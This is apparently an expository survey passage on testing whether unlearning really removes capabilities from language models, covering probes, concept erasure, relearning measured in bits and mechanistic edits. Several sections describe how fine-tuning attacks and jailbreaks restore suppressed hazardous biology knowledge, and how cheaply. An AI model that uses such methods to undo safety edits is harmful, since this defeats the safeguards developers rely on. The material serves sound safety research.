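In their own experiments, they compared BERT's activations with a simple baseline, fixed lists of numbers for single words that ignore the rest of the sentence. In English, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so it recovered about 94% of the information. The baseline left 0.39 bits, which means it recovered about 89%, so the result for BERT is not strong evidence that it knows grammar. BERT did better than the baseline in only five of the eleven languages they tested.

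In Basque, BERT's activations appeared to hold 0.06 bits less information than the baseline. They can't actually hold less, because they also determine which word BERT was given. The probe missed some of the information, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data.

Probing can make a successful removal look like a failure if the probe learns the task itself, or miss a failed removal if the probe is too weak.

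An evaluator can guard against the first error by training the same probe on a retrained model, as Jeon and colleagues did. For arbitrary facts, a split like Deeb and Roger's also guards against it and takes less compute. In the birth month example, the activations may well identify each of the 200 people, but the probe can't infer a month from a name unless the network links the two. If the probe succeeds, the weights must also hold information about the months, because the questions don't contain them.

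Like Deeb and Roger's test, this doesn't work for an ability or a visual class, because a probe that learns to recognise ships from some photographs can apply the same rule to other photographs.

A probe may fail to find a fact because the probe is too weak. The evaluator can try larger probes, more labelled data and other layers, but these don't rule this out. A probe can also only find a fact that the network computes on the inputs being tested. If a model recalls a birth month only when given a password, its activations on ordinary questions might never encode the month, and then even a perfect probe would find nothing.

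### Removal as a guarantee against a class of probes

In concept erasure, the failure of probes becomes the definition of removal. The developer transforms a network's activations so that no predictor in a stated class can recover a concept, such as the gender of the person in a biography. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, write h for the transformation, X for the activations and Z for the concept. The transformed activations are guarded to within ε if

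I_𝓥(h(X) → Z) < ε

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that linear predictors of a concept can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. This is equivalent to each activation having zero covariance with each label.

A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activations. The usual penalties for wrong predictions are convex, so variation around that average output can't lower the average penalty. The predictor therefore can't do better than it would if every activation were replaced by its group's average. If the groups' averages coincide, it can't do better than a predictor that ignores the activations.

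LEACE meets this condition while changing the activations as little as possible, as measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

In LEACE, W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions that are correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Suppose there are two uncorrelated activations and equal numbers of women's and men's biographies. The first activation averages 3 for women's biographies and 1 for men's, while the second averages 1 for both. LEACE sets the first activation to 2 for every biography and leaves the second unchanged.

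Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's last layer, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. Afterwards, a linear classifier could only guess the gender, while accuracy at predicting the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also measured how differently the profession classifier treated men and women in the same profession. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the edited activations. LEACE makes the average activations for men and women equal across all biographies, but not necessarily within each profession, which may be why the gap grew again.

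Ravfogel and colleagues show how even simple classifiers can get around the guarantee. For example, activations could form four equal clusters, one in each quarter of a plane, with women's biographies at the top right and bottom left and men's at the top left and bottom right. Both groups average to the centre, so the activations are linearly guarded. But each quarter contains biographies of only one gender, so a classifier with four labels can predict the quarter, and a second classifier can predict the gender from that label.

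Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the intermediate classifier has only two labels, at least for a simplified family of classifiers. With more labels, the classifier can leak almost the full bit. On BERT's activations for the same biographies, guarded by an earlier linear method, 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. They trained those labels to leak, and classifiers that just chose between two professions leaked much less. The possibility of leakage still matters for language models, because their last step is a choice among thousands of tokens.

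A single straight line beats guessing in the four-cluster example. If it separates the top right cluster from the rest, labelling that cluster "women" and everything else "men" is right for three clusters out of four. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex penalties and a count of right answers isn't convex. But a developer who promises that no linear classifier can do better than chance has to specify how the classifier is scored.

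### What nonlinear erasure costs

A network's later layers and an attacker's best probe are both nonlinear. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier erasure methods against several nonlinear probes and used the most accurate probe each time. Across three datasets, the best earlier methods still left the concept 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance.

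Their method, Obliviator, looks for a smooth function of the activations and a smooth function of the concept that vary together. If no such pair exists in a rich enough family of functions, the activations and the concept are independent. Obliviator trains a series of encoders that gradually reduce this dependence while trying to preserve other information. It reduced the probes' performance to about chance on all three datasets.

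Erasure with Obliviator lowered accuracy on the task that the activations were supposed to serve. Akbari and colleagues plotted this loss throughout the erasure, whereas earlier work had generally reported it only at the end. The loss was smaller when Obliviator could use the labels of the task to be preserved. It was also smaller for activations from Llama and DeepSeek than for those from BERT, presumably because the two more capable models keep gender and profession more separate.

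Seven months later, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, showed that much of this loss came from the erasure method. They train an encoder to remove the concept and a decoder to rebuild the original activations from the encoder's output plus the concept's label. If the decoder succeeds, the encoder can't have lost anything except the concept. On BERT's activations, their method reduced accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance on this dataset, and kept about 74% accuracy at predicting professions without using profession labels. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept about 61% with those labels and 56% without them.

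They also prove that their approach would erase the concept perfectly and keep everything else if three ideal conditions held: the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly, the stripped version is exactly independent of the concept, and the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping. The last condition often fails in practice. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, activations that fully preserve profession also reveal something about gender, so no method can completely erase gender without losing some information about profession.

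*Fundamental Limits* puts a ceiling on what any perfect eraser can keep. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), X is the original activations, A the concept and Z the result of the erasure, and perfect erasure means I(Z; A) = 0. Z depends on the concept only through X, so

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A)

Suppose a network has 1,024 equally likely patterns of activations, half for women and half for men. Identifying a pattern takes 10 bits, or 9 if the gender is already known. A method that erases all information about gender can therefore keep at most 9 bits. A method that keeps 9.5 bits must leave at least half a bit of information about gender.

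An eraser may not be able to reach this ceiling on real data, and the proof assumes a finite number of patterns, none shared between the groups. The ceiling also limits only the number of bits that survive, so the 9 surviving bits may not be the ones the developer needs. Perfect erasure is easy if nothing else has to be preserved, because a function that outputs random numbers achieves it.

Confirming that an eraser has removed all information about a concept is much harder when the eraser keeps other useful information. Belrose and colleagues point out that activations could in principle hold a concept in encrypted form. They conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information is intractable unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

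### The weights that compute the concept

LEACE, Obliviator, and Simai and colleagues' method can all work on activations from a network whose weights stay fixed. The network still computes the concept, and a separate step then removes it from the activations. Anyone with the weights can skip that step.

Belrose and colleagues extended LEACE to whole language models with concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. They fit an eraser to each layer in order, using activations already edited at the earlier layers, because each edit changes what later layers receive. When they erased part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, its average error at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions had no visible effect. The model therefore relied heavily on part-of-speech information, but the ability to compute it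 was still in the weights, and removing the erasers would restore the original model.

Like other forms of suppression, linear erasure offers little protection once the weights are published. Even if a developer multiplied the eraser into the next layer's weights, so that nobody could skip it as a separate step, the earlier layers would still compute the concept, and fine-tuning could teach the next layer to use it again.

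Belrose and colleagues suggest applying the erasers during training, so that the network has to learn without the concept from the start. They don't know whether this would work, because the network might learn to encode the concept in a nonlinear form that a linear eraser doesn't remove.

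## How many bits it takes to bring the capability back

Fine-tuning can bring back a capability that an edit only hid, but it can also teach a network something new. We should be able to distinguish the two by how much information the fine-tuning has to supply. A skill was probably in the network already if it returns after five examples, but probably not if it takes a whole textbook. Researchers have worked out how to measure this information in bits, first for probes and then for whole networks.

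### Sending labels to someone with the same probe

Suppose Carla has a long list of words and the part of speech of each one. Dan has the activations a language model produced for the same words, but not their parts of speech. Carla wants to send him the parts of speech in as few bits as possible.

If they share a trained probe, she can use its predictions as a code. Encoding a label y takes −log₂ p(y | x) bits, where p(y | x) is the probability the probe gives y based on the activations x. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Better predictions therefore make the message shorter.

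But Dan doesn't have the trained probe, and sending its weights would cost bits too. Sequential coding, also called prequential coding, avoids sending them. Carla and Dan agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the exact training procedure. Then they proceed in blocks:

1. Carla sends the first block of labels with a code that treats all K possible labels as equally likely, at log₂ K bits each.
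2. Both of them train a probe on that block. They use the same data and procedure, so their probes are identical.
3. Carla encodes the next block with her probe, and Dan decodes it with his.
4. Both train again on everything sent so far, and they continue until the list is finished.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, call the total the online codelength:

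L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ(block i + 1) is the joint probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block. Carla never sends the probe, but she needs more bits for the early blocks, when the probe still predicts poorly. The total is a description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the extra bits needed while the probe is learning to predict them.

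### A random task with the higher score

Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo, a language model trained on 5.5 billion words. Their list had about 950,000 words and 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they used Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each distinct word has the same random label wherever it appears. Without a probe, the labels would take more than 5,000 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Code, parts of speech | Code, random labels |
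|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 of ELMo, the code for the random labels was 75% longer than the code for parts of speech, even though the probe predicted the random labels more accurately. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that this layer encodes the random labels better than grammar. The layer suits the control task because it represents each word without its context, and a random label depends only on the word. The part of speech often depends on the context too, since "run" can be a noun or a verb.

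The activations at layer 0 identify the word, and the word determines its random label, so anyone with a complete dictionary of the random labels could look the label up. But the probe has to learn that dictionary one word at a time, and Carla needs nearly the full number of bits for the label whenever a new word comes up. Parts of speech follow patterns that many words share, so a probe that has seen a few adverbs ending in "-ly" can guess the next one. The codelength therefore measures how hard it is to extract the labels from the activations, as well as whether they are there at all.

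Mutual information limits how much a code can save:

H(Y) − E[L(Y | X)] ≤ I(X; Y)

A short code therefore proves that the information is present, but a long one doesn't prove that it is absent, for the same reason that a weak probe doesn't.

Voita and Titov also used a second code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for simple probes. At layer 0, the codelength was 163 kilobits for parts of speech and 267 for random labels. The two codes agree so well that needing little data and needing only a small probe seem to be aspects of the same property. The codelengths were also stable across ten probe designs, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to tune the probe by hand before its accuracy separated the two tasks.

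Other researchers soon applied this to removal. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained networks to do a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, while hiding attributes such as gender, race or age from an opponent trained to guess them. Earlier work had shown that a classifier trained afterwards can still recover the attribute even when the opponent ends up guessing at random, so they trained a fresh probe and reported its codelength as well as its score. Labels for the hidden attribute took significantly more bits to send than with a network trained only on the task. This shows that the attribute became harder to extract, but not that it was gone.

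### From a probe to the whole network

An attacker with the weights can train the network itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential coding to this case. Carla and Dan now start with identical copies of a network with weights θ₀. Both have a list of questions, but only Carla has the answers. She encodes each answer using the network's current predictions, Dan decodes it, and both train their copies on it before going on to the next.

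At the end, Dan has the same fine-tuned network as Carla, though sending him its weights directly might have taken billions of bits. The excess description length is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

where ℓ is the cost in bits of answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, n is the number of answers, θ* is the finished network, and L_test is its average cost per answer on new questions. The sum is the length of Carla's whole message. The term after the minus sign is what it would cost to send n new answers with the finished network, so it covers whatever the network still can't predict. The difference is the information that the network took from the training answers and can use on questions it hasn't seen.

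Suppose a tester fine-tunes two edited models on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per answer, the same as random guessing, and finish at 0.1 bits.

The first model stays at 1 bit per answer for the first five answers and then drops straight to 0.1. Carla's message takes 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1 = 14.5 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits leaves an EDL of 4.5 bits.

The second model improves steadily over the 100 answers, averaging 0.55 bits per answer. The message takes about 55 bits, and the EDL is about 45 bits.

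The first model needed little more than an indication of what the tester wanted, while the second had to learn the capability from the data. A tester who compared only the scores before and after would miss this difference.

EDL measures absorbed information, so a negative value would make little sense. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source and no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. Very large learning rates can break the second condition, as can training for so long that the network memorises its examples at the expense of new ones. EDL may then be negative, which means that fine-tuning made the network worse at new questions. A single run can also come out slightly below zero because of chance in the test sample.

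### Random labels, single examples and formats

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases to show what EDL measures. In one, the labels are random, so the network can memorise them but this doesn't help it predict new ones. With k equally likely labels, the message takes about n log₂ k bits, and sending n new labels would take the same number, so EDL is about zero however long the training lasts.

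For arbitrary facts, a low EDL can mean either that the model had almost nothing left to learn or that there was nothing it could learn. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on some people's birthdays and measures the loss on other people's, as in the test with held-out facts. A model that never learned any of them has an EDL of about zero, because one person's birthday can't be predicted from another's. A model that only hides them might recover the whole set after a few examples, which gives a small but positive EDL. To tell these cases apart, the tester also has to check how far the loss fell.

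A single example can provide many bits of information. Suppose a network has 1,024 equally plausible rules for answering, and only one of them gives "yes" to a certain question. Learning that the answer is "yes" identifies the rule and removes 10 bits of uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues use this to explain why a little fine-tuning sometimes has dramatic effects. A pretrained model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows it which kind of reply the user wants, and it then gets thousands of other sums right because it could already add.

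They are wrong, though, to suggest that the mutual information between a label and the rule can greatly exceed the label's entropy. Mutual information is an average, and it can't exceed the entropy of either variable. The "yes" in this example removes 10 bits of uncertainty only because it had a 1-in-1,024 chance, and Carla needs 10 bits to send it. Averaged over both possible answers, the question provides about 0.01 bits. Single examples unlock capabilities because the network has few rules to select from, and selecting one of four takes only 2 bits.

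Format can distort the measurement too. If the training answers all begin "The answer is", the network first learns that easy phrase and the loss drops quickly, but the capability may take much longer to learn. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. This is important for edited models because many of them no longer answer in the expected form. In Doshi and Stickland's test, for example, a Llama model answered only about 5% of the biology questions. Some of the bits needed to restore such a model are used to get it to choose a letter from A to D.

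An average over all test questions can also hide a rare ability. If a newly learned rule saves 1 bit on 1% of questions and nothing on the rest, the average saving is only 0.01 bits per question. A developer worried about one particular toxin may care only about that 1%.

### Eliciting and teaching

A network being taught a new capability may not learn as steadily as the learner in the worked example. Suppose a task depends on 50 separate ideas, and each training example illustrates one of them at random. On average it takes about 225 examples to see all 50, because the last few take a long time to turn up. Donoway and colleagues argue that examples become more valuable as the network approaches full coverage, so EDL per example can rise before it falls. When a network already has the capability, the first examples produce most of the improvement and EDL per example only falls.

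A companion paper, *Bits That Count*, tests this on models from several families and on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It finds that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to elicit a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

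Donoway and colleagues described some of these experiments in advance, and used models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts. The best evidence comes from an intervention in which they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written in operator notation. This turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and cut the information it required by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they didn't have to guess which models had it.

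The number of weights that have to change is another measure of how hard a capability is to restore. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text, so training that few can't have added much new knowledge to the network.

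These results concern capabilities that ordinary pretraining left dormant. An edited model is a harder case because the developer may have chosen the edit to make fine-tuning difficult.

### As costly as teaching a model that never knew

These measurements lead to another definition of removal: a capability is gone when restoring it costs as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. Write C(M) for the lowest cost at which model M reaches some fixed level of performance, using a stated class of training procedures and data. With ε as the tolerance, the edited model passes if

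C(edited) ≥ (1 − ε) · C(retrained)

The effort needed to bring the capability back can be measured in bits, training steps, tokens or money. If the retrained model were the steady learner in the worked example and the edited model were the fast one, the ratio would be 4.5 to 45, and the edited model would fail badly.

Under this definition, a capability can count as removed even though any model can learn it from enough data. The definition also correctly implies that Korean was not removed from Lee and colleagues' edited model, which matched the retrained model's outputs but relearned Korean much faster.

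This definition is nearly useless for a single fact. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on the judge's date of birth must already know the date, and both the edited and the retrained model will learn it after a few repetitions. The definition works for an ability, or for a set of facts large enough that a tester can train on some and ask about the rest.

Fixing the level of performance also matters. Many papers report how many points of accuracy a model regains, but Xiao and colleagues point out that these gains are hard to compare when the models start at different accuracies. A model edited down to 25% has more room to improve than one edited down to 40%. To compare their method with an older one, they saved a copy of each model after every pass through the data, attacked each copy separately, and compared copies that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. The copies edited with their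 method still regained less accuracy.

*UNO* (2025) compared edited image generators with retrained ones after an attack of 50 training steps on 20 examples. Every edited model produced less of the forgotten material than the retrained model for handwritten digits, but more for photographs of celebrities. Neither result could have been predicted from the other, or from how well the edited models seemed to have forgotten before the attack.

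### The price set by filtered pretraining

For large language models, the nearest thing to a retrained model is usually one trained on filtered pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For their strictest version, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of words associated with dangerous biology. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

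Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so they had to fix the test before they could trust it. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also made a second version that doesn't show the model the options side by side and instead compares how probable the model finds each answer.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of papers about related biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, far longer than models protected by methods applied after training. They also fine-tuned every model on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations harmful text produces, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change.

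A model can learn little specialised virology from Wikipedia text of this kind, so the answers that came back after circuit breaking were almost certainly in the weights already. The filtered models' unchanged scores are consistent with the capability being absent, but such a weak attack could also fail to recover a well-hidden capability.

A model's lack of knowledge is a limited safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

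### Costlier than ignorance

*DETER* found models that were up to 20 times harder to teach than one that had never encountered the subject, so lack of knowledge cannot be the only thing that makes a capability hard to restore.

The experiments tried to remove knowledge of medicine. A classifier ranked web documents by their medical content, and the filtered models trained without the top-ranked documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. The suppressed models trained on the same filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made them worse at predicting medical text. Another version of the filter removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. The last group of models went through filtered pretraining and then RMU, the method that disturbs activations.

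The attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted unseen papers as well as a model with no filtering at all. For each model, the researchers used the learning rate and schedule that got there fastest. These are the millions of tokens it took:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Word-level filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
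|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Part of the gap may reflect real differences in knowledge. The filter is imperfect, so the filtered models still learned some medicine from the remaining 80% of the text, and suppression may have stopped the other models from learning it. *DETER* leaves open whether the suppressed models contain less medical knowledge or organise their knowledge in a way that makes medicine slower to learn.

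Some of the results fit the second explanation better. In the two middle-sized models, suppression that began 60% of the way through pretraining made medicine harder to relearn than suppression from the start. In one model, late suppression made medicine 6.8 times as hard to relearn as filtering did, compared with 4.1 times for suppression from the start. In the other, the figures were 16 and 13.5. The models suppressed late had more time to learn medicine undisturbed, so if suppression worked mainly by preventing learning, medicine should have been easier for them to relearn. The late runs also had shorter intervals between suppression steps, but using the shorter interval from the start didn't reproduce the effect.

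Poor performance before the attack didn't predict how many tokens recovery would take either. At the largest size, the RMU model started out somewhat worse than the suppressed model at medical questions, yet it needed about a fourteenth as many tokens to recover.

The definition can be used to rule out removal but not to confirm it. If restoring the capability takes far fewer bits in an edited model than in a retrained one, something survived the edit. If it takes as many bits or more, the capability may be gone, or it may still be there in a network that has become difficult to train. This can happen because some edits flatten or scramble the signals that training relies on, a problem called gradient masking.

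Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, give a formula in which both causes appear. Their measure adds up, over the course of relearning, how far the model's error on the forgotten data still is from the lowest achievable error. It is close in spirit to EDL, but it uses the forgotten examples themselves and not new ones. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they show that

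delay ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) · (L_edited − L_best)

The first factor, the condition number, is the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature of the loss around the edited weights. The second is how badly the edited model does on the forgotten data.

If the loss surface is a valley that curves 100 times more sharply across than along, gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steep direction. Each step then covers only 1% of the remaining distance along the valley, so halving that distance takes about 69 steps. In a round bowl, gradient descent could reach the bottom in one step. A model in the valley may therefore take much longer to relearn than a model in the bowl, even if both start with the same error and the same knowledge. Real networks don't have convex losses, so this calculation is only a guide, but the difficulty is familiar from training them.

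Tran and Woo design an unlearning method to maximise the delay. It trains against the forgotten data while continually mixing random noise into the weights. The noise may well destroy knowledge. But because the method optimises the delay directly, a tester who sees a long delay can't tell how much of it comes from lost knowledge and how much from a loss landscape that slows retraining.

Counting in bits doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. One technique in Lee and colleagues' experiments left a model assigning the correct Korean tokens probabilities below one in a quadrillion. Sending a single label at that probability takes about 50 bits, more than the whole EDL of the steady learner in the worked example. Even if that one label restored the capability, the total would look like the number of bits needed to teach it. A tester should therefore report the number of examples as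 well as bits, and look at the shape of the curve.

When a capability takes many bits to restore, the safety of published weights still depends on whether the capability is absent or the model only resists relearning it. An attacker with a better training method might recover hidden facts in a few steps, but can't extract facts that the weights don't hold.

### The attacker's optimizer, data and budget

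The number of bits needed to relearn a capability depends on the training procedure. Donoway and colleagues note this for EDL: a high learning rate may give a better final result but use more bits early on, while a low one may do the reverse. They recommend holding the procedure fixed when comparing models. That is sensible for science, but an attacker will use whatever works best on the particular model. The true number of bits is the minimum over all procedures, so any measured value is only an upper limit. Trying many learning rates for each model, as *DETER* and Lee and colleagues did, lowers that limit but can't show that it has reached the minimum.

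The developer's own optimizer can also make a capability look more thoroughly removed than it is. Most modern optimizers keep running averages of past updates. *DETER* compared models in which ordinary training and suppression shared these averages with models in which each had its own. In a model with 224 million parameters, sharing tripled the damage to predictions of medical text, from about 8 units of loss to 25, but made the capability easier to restore. Restoring it took 2.5 times as much effort as after filtering alone, compared with 3.4 times when the averages were separate. Nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of the attack. The extra damage had also spread heavily into biology.

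The choice of relearning data matters just as much. *BLUR* (2025) fine-tuned models edited with three methods on texts of varying relevance to what they had forgotten. Closely related text restored the most, but even barely relevant text improved the models' scores on the forgotten questions. Lorem Ipsum, a mock Latin filler text, helped marginally. An attacker may therefore not need any dangerous material, in which case the number of tokens of virology papers needed for relearning would not measure how hard the capability is to restore.

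Training on false material doesn't reliably protect a model either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately incorrect biology into the last stage of training, hoping to make the facts harder to learn later. The models seemed to learn slightly more slowly during attacks, but the false documents often raised their scores on the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

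Even the two filtering experiments give very different figures. *DETER*'s filtered model with a billion parameters caught up after about 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models had still not caught up after 305 million, some 3,000 times as many. The models differ in size and subject, but much of the gap probably comes from how each experiment measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting PubMed papers by learning how medical researchers write, which is largely a matter of format, but answering specialised questions about viruses requires particular facts. *DETER* found a similar contrast within a single experiment. Its suppressed models took about nine times as many tokens to catch up on PubMed text as models trained with word-level filtering, but on medical questions they had lost their advantage by the end of the attack.

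None of these attacks would be hard for a determined attacker to carry out. Restoring the capability in the largest suppressed model took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining data. The attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run several thousand more.

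They think that good data may be harder to get than computing power. Building the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and those cover only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Collecting truly hazardous documents would take rarer expertise. Nobody knows how much of that effort an attacker could skip and still get a useful dataset, so the number of tokens an attacker needs can't yet be converted into a dollar cost.

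## Finding and deleting the mechanism

A model that relearns a capability slowly may have lost it, or may just have become hard to train. Someone who could see the computation behind the capability could tell which. Under a mechanistic definition, a developer has removed a capability when no set of components in the network still performs the computation behind it. This is stricter than requiring the model to fail at the task, because a network can perform a computation that doesn't affect its output.

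Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind Llama and most other language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process the information at each token separately. Each token has a running total, to which every component adds its output. After the last layer, the network turns the last token's total into a score for every possible next token.

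### Looking up a fact and giving the answer

Suppose a model has to complete "Honus Wagner plays the sport of". Building on earlier studies of factual recall, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. In fact lookup, certain MLPs add what the model has learned about Wagner, including his sport, to the residual stream at his name. In attribute extraction, later components copy the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word, "baseball".

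Researchers find such components by ablation and activation patching. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zeros, or with its output on an unrelated prompt, to see whether the network's performance depends on it. In activation patching, they corrupt a run and then paste in the component's activity from a normal run, to see whether that activity is enough to restore the right answer.

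In an idealised version of the example, the results would look like this:

| Intervention | Next word | Sport readable at Wagner's name |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseball | yes |
| Ablate extraction | wrong | yes |
| Ablate lookup | wrong | no |
| Ablate lookup, then patch in its normal output | baseball | yes |

Either ablation makes the output wrong, so a wrong output doesn't show which one removed the fact. If a developer only breaks extraction, the model may still retrieve the sport by a different route when the question is in another format.

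A widely used form of patching is causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the normal activations at a few layers at a time and calculate

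tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_normal − p_noised)

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.6, their tracing effect would be about 0.65.

### Editing the lookup layers

Guo, Syed and colleagues suspected that causal tracing mostly finds extraction components, because it scores components by their effect on the output. They tested this on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes. For comparison, they made the same edits to components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components and the whole network.

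Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where models edited this way gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. Guo, Syed and colleagues also used Deeb and Roger's method, retraining the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asking about the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. In support of the explanation, probes on the early layers could still predict the original sport almost perfectly after the edits guided by causal tracing.

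The relearning result covers only this one task. For a set of more varied facts, the forgotten answers didn't come back whichever components the researchers had edited, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods. The edits also replaced each athlete's sport with one of the two wrong ones, rather than making the model ignorant of it. By Deeb and Roger's definition, even a perfect edit of this kind would leave more than half a bit of information about each athlete's sport in the weights, because the wrong answer rules out one of the three sports.

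### A vector for Harry Potter

Another approach is to look for a concept in the weights themselves. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed lists of numbers, or vectors:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_n v_n

The vectors v are part of the network's weights, while the multipliers m depend on the input. Researchers can pass any single vector through the network's last step to see which tokens it makes more likely. For one vector in Llama 2, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Vol", "Herm" and "wand".

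Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, built a benchmark called ConceptVectors from such cases. The open models Llama 2 and OLMo each have 352,256 candidate vectors. The researchers discarded the least promising 30%, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of the rest pointed to one concept, and reviewed the best by hand. They then added noise to each chosen vector and kept the 285 for which this changed the model's answers about that vector's concept but left answers about other concepts much the same.

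They used standard unlearning methods to make the models forget each concept, then compared each vector's top 200 tokens before and after. Fine-tuning methods greatly reduced the models' ability to answer questions about the concept but hardly changed the vectors. In Llama 2, about 198 of the 200 tokens typically stayed the same.

Those vectors were still in use. Hong and colleagues tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, on models edited to forget ten of the concepts. With one common unlearning method, the average multiplier on the concept's vector rose from 2.14 for ordinary questions to as much as 3.51 under a jailbreak, compared with 2.50 in the original model without a jailbreak. The fine-tuning had mostly reduced the multipliers, and the jailbreaks raised them again.

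Deleting the vector directly was more precise but did not fully remove the concept. In Llama 2, deleting one vector reduced the similarity between the edited model's answers and the original's, where 1 means identical, to 0.53 on questions about the concept and only to 0.95 on other questions. Gradient ascent reduced these scores to 0.12 and 0.17, so it suppressed the concept more thoroughly but damaged other answers almost as much. After the vector was deleted, the score on the concept was still 0.53, which suggests that other weights also contribute to it. One jailbreak that used a less common language made the vector less active, possibly because the model relies on different vectors in that language.

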